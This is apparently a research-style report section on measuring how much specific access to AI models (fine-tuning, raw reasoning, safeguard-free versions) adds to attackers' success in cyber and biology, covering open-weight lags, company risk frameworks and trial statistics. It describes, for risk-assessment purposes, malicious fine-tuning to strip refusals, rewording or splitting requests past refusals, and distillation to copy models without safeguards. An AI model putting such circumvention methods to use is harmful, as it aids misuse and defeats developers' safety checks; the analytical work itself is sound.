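Analysts usually express the gap as a lag, meaning the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. Earlier estimates were broad. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues cite a range of 6 to 12 months from work published in 2024 and 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gap at less than a year on prominent general benchmarks. More specific figures are now available for computer attacks.

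| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Approximate lag | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | AISI's 70 short tasks |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | The same tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI's simulated company network |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 months to release, 5 to open weights | Three newer AISI networks |
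| GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier of the time | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI's cyber index |

AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag had shortened by July 2026. AISI treats the simulated network results as weaker evidence than the short task results because it had only a few networks. The networks also had no active defenders.

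The newest results come from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. The model matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched in June, on three networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" while openly available models have become more capable. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar but slightly longer gap from the research group Epoch AI.

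Single releases can give a different impression. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, released in July, performed significantly below the most recent closed models in a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But it was a clear advance for open models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, while the best earlier open-weight model scored 24%.

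The biology figures are older and less informative. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that in August 2025 OpenAI found gpt-oss-120b only 1.2 percentage points behind its closed frontier model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. The best open and closed models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Judging by this test alone, withholding a closed model would have denied an attacker very little. But a written test cannot measure whether someone could do the work in a laboratory, and models that score close together on one test may differ on a harder one. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, also from August 2025, reports that gpt-oss did worse than the closed model o3 even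 after OpenAI had trained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

Applying the cyber lag to biology would be a mistake. AISI says its results do not support inferences about other abilities, and open developers may filter biological material out of their training data while keeping the programming knowledge that a hacker needs.

Even within cyber, a lag in months is not an estimate of uplift. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the lag between releases from the time an attacker takes to switch models and from an actual attack. A short lag can also come with a large difference in ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a hardened simulated network that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into. With their cyber safeguards disabled, two of its successors broke in on every completed run. When ability jumps like this,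 an attacker one model behind may have almost no chance at a task that the newest model nearly always completes.

Fine-tuning a year-old model probably adds little hacking ability beyond what open-weight models already provide, but fine-tuning the newest model could add a great deal for some months. When researchers request fine-tuning access, a developer could therefore offer it on an older model if their work does not depend on the latest one.

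### When an alternative cancels the added risk

Williams and colleagues give three conditions: attackers know about the alternative, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. These conditions apply only if the two models are equally capable. Because of the lag, a new frontier model usually has no equally capable alternative. Suppose, though, that a developer is considering fine-tuning access to an older hosted model, and that an equally capable open-weight model exists.

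Awareness is probably the easiest condition to meet here, because people who know how to fine-tune a model generally know that open-weight models exist. But they may not know which one is best for a particular attack, since developers and governments often keep details of dangerous abilities private. Someone who has stolen a researcher's account may know even less and use whatever the account offers.

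Switching to an open model is more of an obstacle. On a hosted service, the user uploads examples and the developer supplies the hardware and training software. With an open model, the attacker has to arrange both. A competent organisation can do this quickly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* mentions that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, turned to its own copy of GLM-5.2 after commercial models refused to analyse material from a live attack. But Hugging Face employs specialists in this kind of work, and a lone amateur might lose weeks or give up.

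The remaining condition depends on what fine-tuning changes. If the hosted model still refuses harmful requests, an attacker can use it for difficult but harmless-looking steps and give the rest to an open model, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments. If fine-tuning removes the refusals, the hosted model can do both kinds of step, and the open model may add nothing. The two could still complement each other if, for example, one were better at finding flaws and the other at exploiting them. A developer can test this by giving the same testers both models at once.

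Partial failures of these conditions can be put into numbers. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success with either the fine-tuned hosted model or the open alternative, no better chance with both, and a 2% chance with neither. If 70% of the attackers in question would know about the open model and manage to run it, the affordance adds nothing for them. It adds 8 points for the other 30%, so the average uplift is

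0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points.

A laboratory test in which both models scored 10% would have suggested an uplift of zero.

### Marginal risk in company frameworks

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that describe how they assess severe risks and what safeguards they require. The version of Anthropic's framework used below took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. The other entries give the wording that Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025.

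| Company and date of framework | Compared with | What the comparison can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The best models of 2023, as an example, for one threshold; other developers' models for marginal analysis | Whether a model is dangerous; whether to proceed when industry-wide risk is high |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer's highly capable system with weaker safeguards | How strong OpenAI's own safeguards must be |
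| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models of similar ability with weaker security | How well it protects its weights |
| Meta, February 2025 | The world without this particular model | Whether the model reaches the critical threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Whether a model has a dangerous capability, and to what degree |

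OpenAI sets the most explicit conditions for relaxing safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that the other system exists and lacks comparable protection, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer. That promise prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but its safeguards could still fall far if a rival's were very weak.

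Google DeepMind's framework leaves the company more discretion. Version 3.0 allows competitor comparisons to justify deployment without specifying a method, which is partly why *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered the company's score for defining risk tolerance. Microsoft's wording comes closest to using the best open alternative as the baseline, since it names open-weight models. Meta's threshold is the hardest to cross because any adequate substitute would keep a model below it, though Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies this in practice.

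Anthropic uses two baselines for different purposes. One of its thresholds concerns AI that could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons without the world-leading specialist it would "otherwise" need to recruit. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has access only to the best AI models of 2023. This is a pre-AI baseline in Alaga and Chen's sense, so rivals catching up does not by itself put a dangerous model below the threshold. The corresponding threshold for known weapons gives no comparison year. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described a fixed 2023 baseline as Anthropic's general practice for assessing risk before safeguards.

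Anthropic may use a post-AI baseline when it decides whether to go ahead. Its policy defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower in light of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little marginal risk.

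This is a change of principle. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In October 2024, Anthropic added a clause that let it consider weaker safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, but said this situation had not yet arisen.

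### The objection from total risk

Critics argue that marginal reasoning lets companies excuse risks that nobody should accept. A laboratory with a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic could not defend itself by pointing to another laboratory that was just as careless. Williams and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

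In the laboratory example, if each of three laboratories has an independent 1% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 2.97%, and the third laboratory adds 0.98 percentage points of that. Its marginal risk is almost its whole risk, so the risk from the other two doesn't excuse it. If each has a 50% chance, the total is 87.5% and the third adds only 12.5 points. When accidents are independent, a laboratory's marginal risk is therefore much smaller than its own risk only if the total is already unacceptably high.

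Biosecurity has a precedent for comparing added risk with the risk that already exists. Williams and colleagues note that people sometimes regard another laboratory working with a widely studied virus as a relatively small addition, and work with a new pathogen as a much larger one. But strict regulation of those laboratories limits the total risk, and AI companies do not have a comparable system. Each laboratory also creates a separate chance of an accident, whereas an attacker chooses among AI models and may gain nothing from a second model that does the same job as the first. An estimate that a model adds little misuse risk can therefore be accurate whether the total risk is low or high.

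Another criticism is that a company can always satisfy a marginal limit by taking smaller steps, as with the ten 0.9-point grants described earlier. Limiting the total risk each company adds over a year would prevent this, but ten companies could still each use their full allowance.

Every developer has to ask what will change if it refuses access, and marginal reasoning is a way to answer that question. Uplift should therefore inform the decision, but low uplift is not enough to show that the resulting level of risk is acceptable. A company might also have options besides granting and refusing access, such as publishing its estimate of the total risk or agreeing joint limits with its rivals.

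*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the systems they expect competitors to release in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Anthropic's word "unavoidably" fits an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, but it may not fit a model that a rival plans to release next year, especially if the rival is watching what Anthropic does. An estimate of uplift should therefore compare the access only with alternatives that attackers can already get, and show any forecast separately.

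The procedural rules in Anthropic's policy partly address the objection by making it harder to hide a high total risk behind a low marginal figure. But they do not limit absolute risk, so with the required analysis and approvals, Anthropic could proceed at a level it had called significant. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers commit to standards at least as strict as the current ecosystem's and share enough information for others to check. That would discourage a race to the bottom, but a standard tied to other companies' standards could still fall if those companies all lowered theirs.

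### Reporting both baselines

A developer can report both comparisons with little extra arithmetic. Write *p*(now + *a*) for the attacker's chance of success with today's tools and the new affordance, *p*(now) for the chance without the affordance, and *p*(2023) for the chance with the tools of 2023. Then

*p*(now + *a*) − *p*(2023) = [*p*(now + *a*) − *p*(now)] + [*p*(now) − *p*(2023)].

The left side is the total increase since 2023. The first bracket is the uplift from the affordance, and the second is the increase that had already happened. In the example that opened this section, if 2023 tools gave the same 1% chance as search engines and textbooks, the equation becomes 6 = 1 + 5. A developer that reported only the 1 would hide how dangerous the situation had become, while reporting only the 6 would suggest that refusing fine-tuning could prevent the whole increase.

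All three numbers should be chances of success, and the differences between them should be given in percentage points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains why relative increases mislead: a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

An experiment could produce both figures with three groups of testers: one limited to 2023 tools, one with today's tools, and one with today's tools and the affordance. The 2023 group is difficult to recreate because companies retire old models, websites change, and testers cannot forget what they have learned from newer AI. These problems make the 2023 figure less certain. If testers draw on recent knowledge, the figure will probably be too high, which would make the increase since 2023 look too small. Researchers could instead reuse results from a study run in 2023, provided that the tasks and the testers'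 skills were similar.

"Pre-AI" can also refer to two different comparisons. The equation above assumes the attacker has every tool available today, including other companies' models. An analyst could instead assume the attacker has only 2023 tools and this developer's model. If adding the model raised the chance of success from 1% to 5%, it could add 4 percentage points by itself, even though withdrawing fine-tuning now would remove only 1. This second comparison is better for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and it seems to be the one Anthropic's footnote refers to. The equation's total is better for tracking the world's exposure.

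The two baselines support different decisions. If the post-AI figure is high, the developer has a strong reason to refuse the affordance or add safeguards. If both the post-AI figure and the total increase are low, the developer can grant access with less concern. If the affordance adds little to a total that is already high, refusing one researcher will do little good, and the developer should report the total to regulators, other companies and others who can act on it.

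## Measuring the change in success rates

Once a developer has chosen a baseline, it can test how much a permission helps attackers. For the researcher who wants to fine-tune a model, the test would compare attackers who can fine-tune it with otherwise identical attackers who cannot. Few published studies are this narrow. Most compare whole models, or people with AI to people without it, so an analyst has to work out how much of the result comes from any one permission.

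### Testing with the permission on and off

The tester picks tasks that represent parts of an attack and gives them to two groups. Both groups use the same model, tools, time and number of attempts, but only one group can fine-tune the model. In a model test, each group consists of copies of the model working alone. In a human trial, people use the model, and the tester assigns them to groups at random so that neither group is more skilled.

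Equal effort includes effort to get past the safeguards. After a refusal, an attacker without fine-tuning would reword the request or split it into harmless-looking pieces. If testers without fine-tuning accept every refusal, fine-tuning will appear to provide help that an attacker could have got without it.

Another group uses the best open alternative, modified as an attacker would. The results below are invented for illustration.

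| Group | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hosted model without fine-tuning | 4% |
| Hosted model with fine-tuning | 10% |
| Best open alternative | 8% |

Fine-tuning raises the hosted model's success rate by 6 percentage points. But an attacker who is refused fine-tuning would turn to the open model and succeed 8% of the time, so the uplift is only 2 points. If attackers use whichever single tool works best, then

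uplift = max(*p*on, *p*open) − max(*p*off, *p*open),

where *p*on and *p*off are the hosted model's success rates with and without the affordance, and *p*open is the open model's.

This shortcut fails if attackers gain by using both models together, as they did in Jones and colleagues' experiments. The tester then needs one group with the open model and the ordinary hosted model, and another with the open model and the fine-tuned hosted model. If these groups succeeded 9% and 14% of the time, the uplift would be 5 percentage points. This comparison matches the definition of marginal uplift exactly, because attackers have the baseline tools in both groups. A developer that can run only two groups should choose these. The separate groups still help explain where the uplift comes from.

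### Differences, ratios and intervals

Let *p*₀ be the success rate without the affordance and *p*₁ the rate with it. The absolute difference is *p*₁ − *p*₀, in percentage points. The ratio, often called the risk ratio, is *p*₁/*p*₀.

Ratios mislead when the starting rate is tiny. An affordance that raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000 has a ratio of 5 but a difference of 0.004 percentage points. Another that raises the chance from 20% to 30% has a ratio of 1.5 but a difference of 10 points. Over 1,000 attempts, the first would add 0.04 successful attacks on average, and the second would add 100. A small difference can still matter if the attack would kill enough people. Reporting the success rates with and without the affordance lets readers calculate whichever comparison they need.

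Ratios are also unstable when successes are rare. If 3 of 200 people succeed with the affordance and 1 of 200 without it, the ratio is 3. One more lucky success in the group without the affordance would halve the ratio, and one fewer success would make it undefined.

A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected a result. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For large groups of *n*₁ and *n*₀ people, an approximate interval for the difference is

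(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*₀].

If 10 of 100 attempts succeed with access and 5 of 100 succeed without it, the difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.3 to 12.3. The data are compatible with no uplift and with an uplift of 12 points. A developer deciding whether to grant dangerous access should pay particular attention to the upper end of the interval.

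### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss is the most detailed published model test of an open-weight release. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated harms by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, because the attacker can train the refusals away. OpenAI therefore examined how capable gpt-oss could become at biology and hacking after what it called malicious fine-tuning, and whether it would then surpass existing models.

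The assumed attacker was a skilled team with strong training infrastructure, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This team could not have built a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but it could do a lot of further training. OpenAI played the attacker, using its most effective training methods. It cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without damaging the model's general abilities, then trained separate versions to do as well as possible at biology and at hacking.

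The open-weight comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese companies. The closed model was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold in both fields.

| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Clearly better on one, about level or slightly better on the others |
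| Four biology tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks | Both 0% unless given hints | Not compared |

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, but would not substantially advance the frontier. This contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

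OpenAI did not give the Chinese models the same further training or tools as gpt-oss, and it acknowledges that this underestimates what an attacker could get from them. The comparison therefore exaggerates both gpt-oss's lead and the risk added by its release. OpenAI still found that risk to be small, so correcting the bias would strengthen its conclusion, whereas the same bias would have cast doubt on a finding of large added risk. The closest to an equal comparison was between the released gpt-oss without browsing and the other open models as released. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those other models already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well.

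The results could also be biased in the other direction. OpenAI says that it used little training data and simple tools, so it may not have reached the worst case for gpt-oss. An attacker with more resources might get more out of gpt-oss, but perhaps also more out of competing models. The results therefore probably understate the absolute capability of gpt-oss, but it is unclear how this affects the measured difference between models.

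#### Reading the study as a test of fine-tuning

OpenAI tested gpt-oss before and after malicious fine-tuning, which is close to comparing a model with and without a single affordance. The change was large on some biology tests. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version exceeded OpenAI's approximate expert baseline of 20%. Some of the improvement came from removing refusals, and some from better skills and use of the web.

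Fine-tuning did much less for hacking. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Web browsing gave useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, which the model's ordinary training was already meant to correct.

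A developer considering whether to offer fine-tuning access can therefore start with a quick check of how often the hosted model refuses the tasks in question. If it rarely refuses and has already been trained heavily on similar tasks, fine-tuning may add little. If it refuses nearly all of them, fine-tuning could add a great deal, unless an open model can already do them.

For biology, the study used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 to represent the most that an attacker could get by defeating the ordinary model's safeguards. This is a reasonable upper limit when comparing whole models. But an on/off test of helpful-only access could not also use a helpful-only model as the "off" condition, because the uplift would be zero by construction.

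#### Counting attempts

A success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. OpenAI fitted a version of this formula that allows for attempts failing for related reasons, and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. That many attempts might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching published code in private, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

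The uplift can depend on the number of attempts as well as on the success rates. Suppose an affordance raises the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 2%.

| Independent attempts | Without the affordance | With it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| 50 | 39.5% | 63.6% | 24 points |
| 500 | 99.3% | Nearly 100% | 0.7 points |

A tester who reports the uplift should say how many attempts each group had. The estimate should use the number of attempts the attacker could make before running out of money or getting caught.

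### Hiding a model's reasoning from copiers

Anthropic has run a test that comes close to isolating one form of access to a hosted model, the ability to read its raw reasoning. Raw reasoning helps rivals copy the model by distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) counts distillation methods that involve written reasoning among the most urgent. The misuse risk is that the copy will lack the original's safeguards, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* treats as likely.

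Anthropic tested two defences and described the test in a risk report published on 14 August 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company shows users a summary of the model's reasoning, and it has a smaller model shorten "connector text", the visible commentary that the main model writes between tool uses. To measure the effect of these defences, Anthropic trained base models, which have had only their initial general training, on transcripts from its live service. The defences clearly reduced how much these models gained in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed.

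Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model scores 20 points on a hacking test, 50 after training on transcripts with full reasoning, and 35 after training on transcripts with summaries. Full reasoning gives a gain of 30 points and summaries a gain of 15, so access to the raw text adds 15 points for the copier. The starting score cancels out of this difference, but you need it to say that summaries "halve the gain". ai.rud.is gives the direction of the real results without figures, which is enough to show that raw reasoning matters for hacking but not to estimate how much.

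The test falls short of a full estimate of uplift in several ways. Summarising both kinds of text withholds two affordances at once, so measuring the effect of either would require changing it alone. The test also uses customers' transcripts, but a copier who wanted hacking skills would ask hacking questions, and might lose more from the summaries than an average transcript suggests. The result should also depend on scale, since the Frontier Model Forum notes that the copy's capabilities depend partly on the number of outputs collected and the computing power available. Anthropic's definition of a successful attack, as ai.rud.is reports it, starts at roughly 10,000 transcripts.

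The baseline should also include what a copier could do if denied Claude's reasoning. Anyone can run an open-weight reasoning model and read everything it writes, so the copier could train on that instead. Training an additional copy on the best open model's reasoning would show how much of the 15 points in the example the copier could not have gained elsewhere. The copier might also defeat the defences, which Anthropic called "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass.

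### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Staff assessed the results without knowing who had used AI.

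The five tasks used harmless substitutes to represent parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. They received goals but no instructions. The main outcome was whether they succeeded at all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus.

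Four of the 77 people with language models achieved this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The results for individual tasks were as follows.

| Task | Difference in success, percentage points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
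| Growing cells | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing virus | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Measuring RNA has the highest ratio but a smaller difference than growing cells, because few people in either group succeeded at measuring RNA. None of the differences is statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly explain each one.

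To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of those steps, the share of participants who succeeded was larger in the language-model group than in the group without models. Participants with models also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner than those without. After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value given the data and the statistical model's assumptions, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The evidence therefore suggests that language models helped modestly, but the interval includes 1, so they may not have helped at all.

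In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is not very worried by a figure like 1.42. He is more concerned about AI letting people do things they could not otherwise do at all. An average ratio is badly suited to detecting that change, because the success rate without AI would be close to zero and the ratio would be enormous or undefined. The absolute rates would be easier to interpret.

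#### Which part of the access the trial measured

The language models in this trial had no safety classifiers enabled. Participants therefore received two things at once, the models and the removal of one kind of safeguard. The trial had no group that used the models with classifiers on, so it cannot separate their effects. In symbols,

*p*(models, classifiers off) − *p*(internet) = [*p*(models, classifiers off) − *p*(models, classifiers on)] + [*p*(models, classifiers on) − *p*(internet)].

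The trial estimated the left side at −1.4 points. The first bracket is the effect of switching off the classifiers, and many pairs of values for the two brackets would give the same total.

It may still be possible to set an upper limit on the effect of switching off the classifiers. If people with ordinary access to the models would do at least as well as people with only the internet, the second bracket is zero or more, so the effect can be no larger than the total. The upper end of the interval would then make the limit about 7 points for these novices, models and tasks. The assumption about ordinary access is plausible but not certain, because a model can also waste a beginner's time. In the DNA task, the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

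The trial also lacked a group with an open-weight model. Its control group had no language models, so the comparison was pre-AI in Alaga and Chen's sense. An attacker who was denied a filter-free hosted model today could use an open-weight model instead, so even a large effect in this trial would not have shown that denying access to the hosted models would prevent much misuse.

### Novices at a computer

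In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on biology work that needs no laboratory. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered biology questions, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks without them. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did longer tasks, generally one each, either with models or without them. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

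After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that language models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 12 percentage points. Their abstract describes assisted novices as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But 17 divided by 5 is only about 3.4. The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success:

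odds ratio = [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)].

The odds ratio is close to the ordinary ratio when success is rare, but the two diverge as success becomes more common. From a starting rate of 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean an increase to about 81%, or 1.6 times the starting rate. If the starting rate here was exactly 5%, the published interval corresponds to assisted accuracy between about 12% and 27%, a gain of 7 to 22 percentage points.

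| Benchmark | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| DNA fragment programming task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Assisted novices did better on every benchmark except the long virology task. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they gave all participants the key scientific paper, though they also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If access to that paper explains the result, the task shows how a stronger baseline can remove most of the uplift.

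These results are stronger evidence that AI helps than the laboratory results are, but they come from a small number of people. Ten participants supplied all the answers on six of the benchmarks. All participants knew whether they were using AI, and some had tested language models before, which an ordinary attacker might not have done.

Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with language models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, and concluded that the safeguards barely reduced dangerous use. If safeguards rarely blocked participants, removing them would have helped participants little on these tasks. But a participant who says nothing about refusals may not have encountered any, and many of the questions came from standard benchmarks rather than openly malicious requests. Neither of these studies ran an on/off trial, which would compare people whose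 models had safeguards with people whose models did not.

### How many people a trial needs

The laboratory trial's intervals were wide partly because the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to complete the central tasks. They calculated that about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. This chance is the trial's statistical power. Given the internet group's actual success rate, they estimate that the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, roughly an increase from 6.6% to 12%.

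To plan a trial, the researchers choose the smallest difference worth detecting, the power, and a significance level, which is the chance of announcing a difference when none exists. Let *p̄* be the average of *p*₀ and *p*₁. For 80% power and a two-sided significance level of 5%, each group needs about

*n* = {1.96 √[2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)] + 0.84 √[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)]}² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. For success rates of 5% and 10%, *p̄* is 7.5% and the calculation is

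*n* = (1.96 × 0.3725 + 0.84 × 0.3708)² / 0.05² ≈ 435.

| Success without the affordance | Success with it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 76 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,319 |
| 5% | 6% | 8,158 |

A two-group trial would therefore need 870 people to distinguish a 5% success rate from a 10% one. If each spent the maximum laboratory time that Hong and colleagues allowed, the total would be nearly 136,000 hours. Testing only for an increase, as they did, would reduce the number needed from 435 to about 343 per group. No trial of this kind could feasibly detect a difference of one percentage point, which might be the whole effect of a single permission.

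A small enough trial will nearly always produce "no significant difference", so a developer should not treat that result as evidence that a permission is safe. It could instead decide in advance how much uplift it would tolerate and require the upper end of the interval to fall below that level. Medical researchers use a similar method, called a non-inferiority trial, to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. If the true success rate were 5% in both groups, about 235 people per group would give an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of 5 points or more, using a one-sided 5% significance level. Too small a trial would usually fail to justify the access, so developers would have a reason to run larger ones.

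Model tests are easier to repeat because a developer can run hundreds of attempts overnight. But 435 attempts at 15 tasks are less informative than one attempt at each of 435 tasks, because a model that fails a task once often fails it again for the same reason. Using the same tasks with the affordance on and off removes some of the noise from differences between tasks, but the result still may not apply to other tasks. Measuring partial progress can also provide more information per attempt, as the 22 steps did in the laboratory trial, but it requires assuming that someone who gets further in a trial is more likely to finish in the real world.

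### Proxies, ceilings and weak elicitation

Testers measure success on proxy tasks rather than real attacks with pandemic viruses, and the choice of proxy can determine the result. The two studies of novices used models from roughly the same period. One found that accuracy on computer-based tasks more than tripled. The other, a laboratory trial, found no clear change in who completed the central tasks, and both of its groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. These results are compatible because answering a difficult question about cells takes knowledge, while growing cells also takes manual skill and the ability to spot contamination.

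The laboratory trial was itself a proxy, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than combining them into one project. Suppose an affordance raises the chance of success at one stage from 20% to 60%, and the attacker has a 1% chance of getting through all the other stages. The chance of success for the whole attack rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. This is still a threefold increase, but the difference is 0.4 percentage points instead of 40. Even the ratio stays the same only if the affordance leaves the other stages unchanged. A result from one stage should therefore not be used in an estimate as the uplift for the whole attack.

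Hacking tests are closer to the real activity, since both happen on computers. But OpenAI's training challenges included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and its simulated networks were simpler than a company's. Without hints, every model scored zero on those networks. A test that is too hard for both groups shows no uplift, even if the affordance helps with the real activity. A score of zero is also uncertain when there are few attempts. After 20 independent failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

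A test that is too easy causes the same problem. If a model without the affordance scores 97%, the affordance can add at most 3 points. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, and strong models now saturate many benchmarks. According to ai.rud.is, this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI could automate research. Saturation also makes an open model look as good as a closed one, so analysts underestimate the uplift from access to the closed one. Until someone builds harder tasks, developers may have to rely on other evidence, which outsiders may be unable to check. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress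 and an internal survey of model use.

Weak elicitation can push an estimate either way, depending on which group it affects.

| Weakness in the test | Likely error in the uplift |
|---|---|
| Testers without the affordance give up when the model refuses | Too high |
| The open alternative gets less training or poorer tools | Too high |
| Testers with the affordance do not know how to use it well | Too low |
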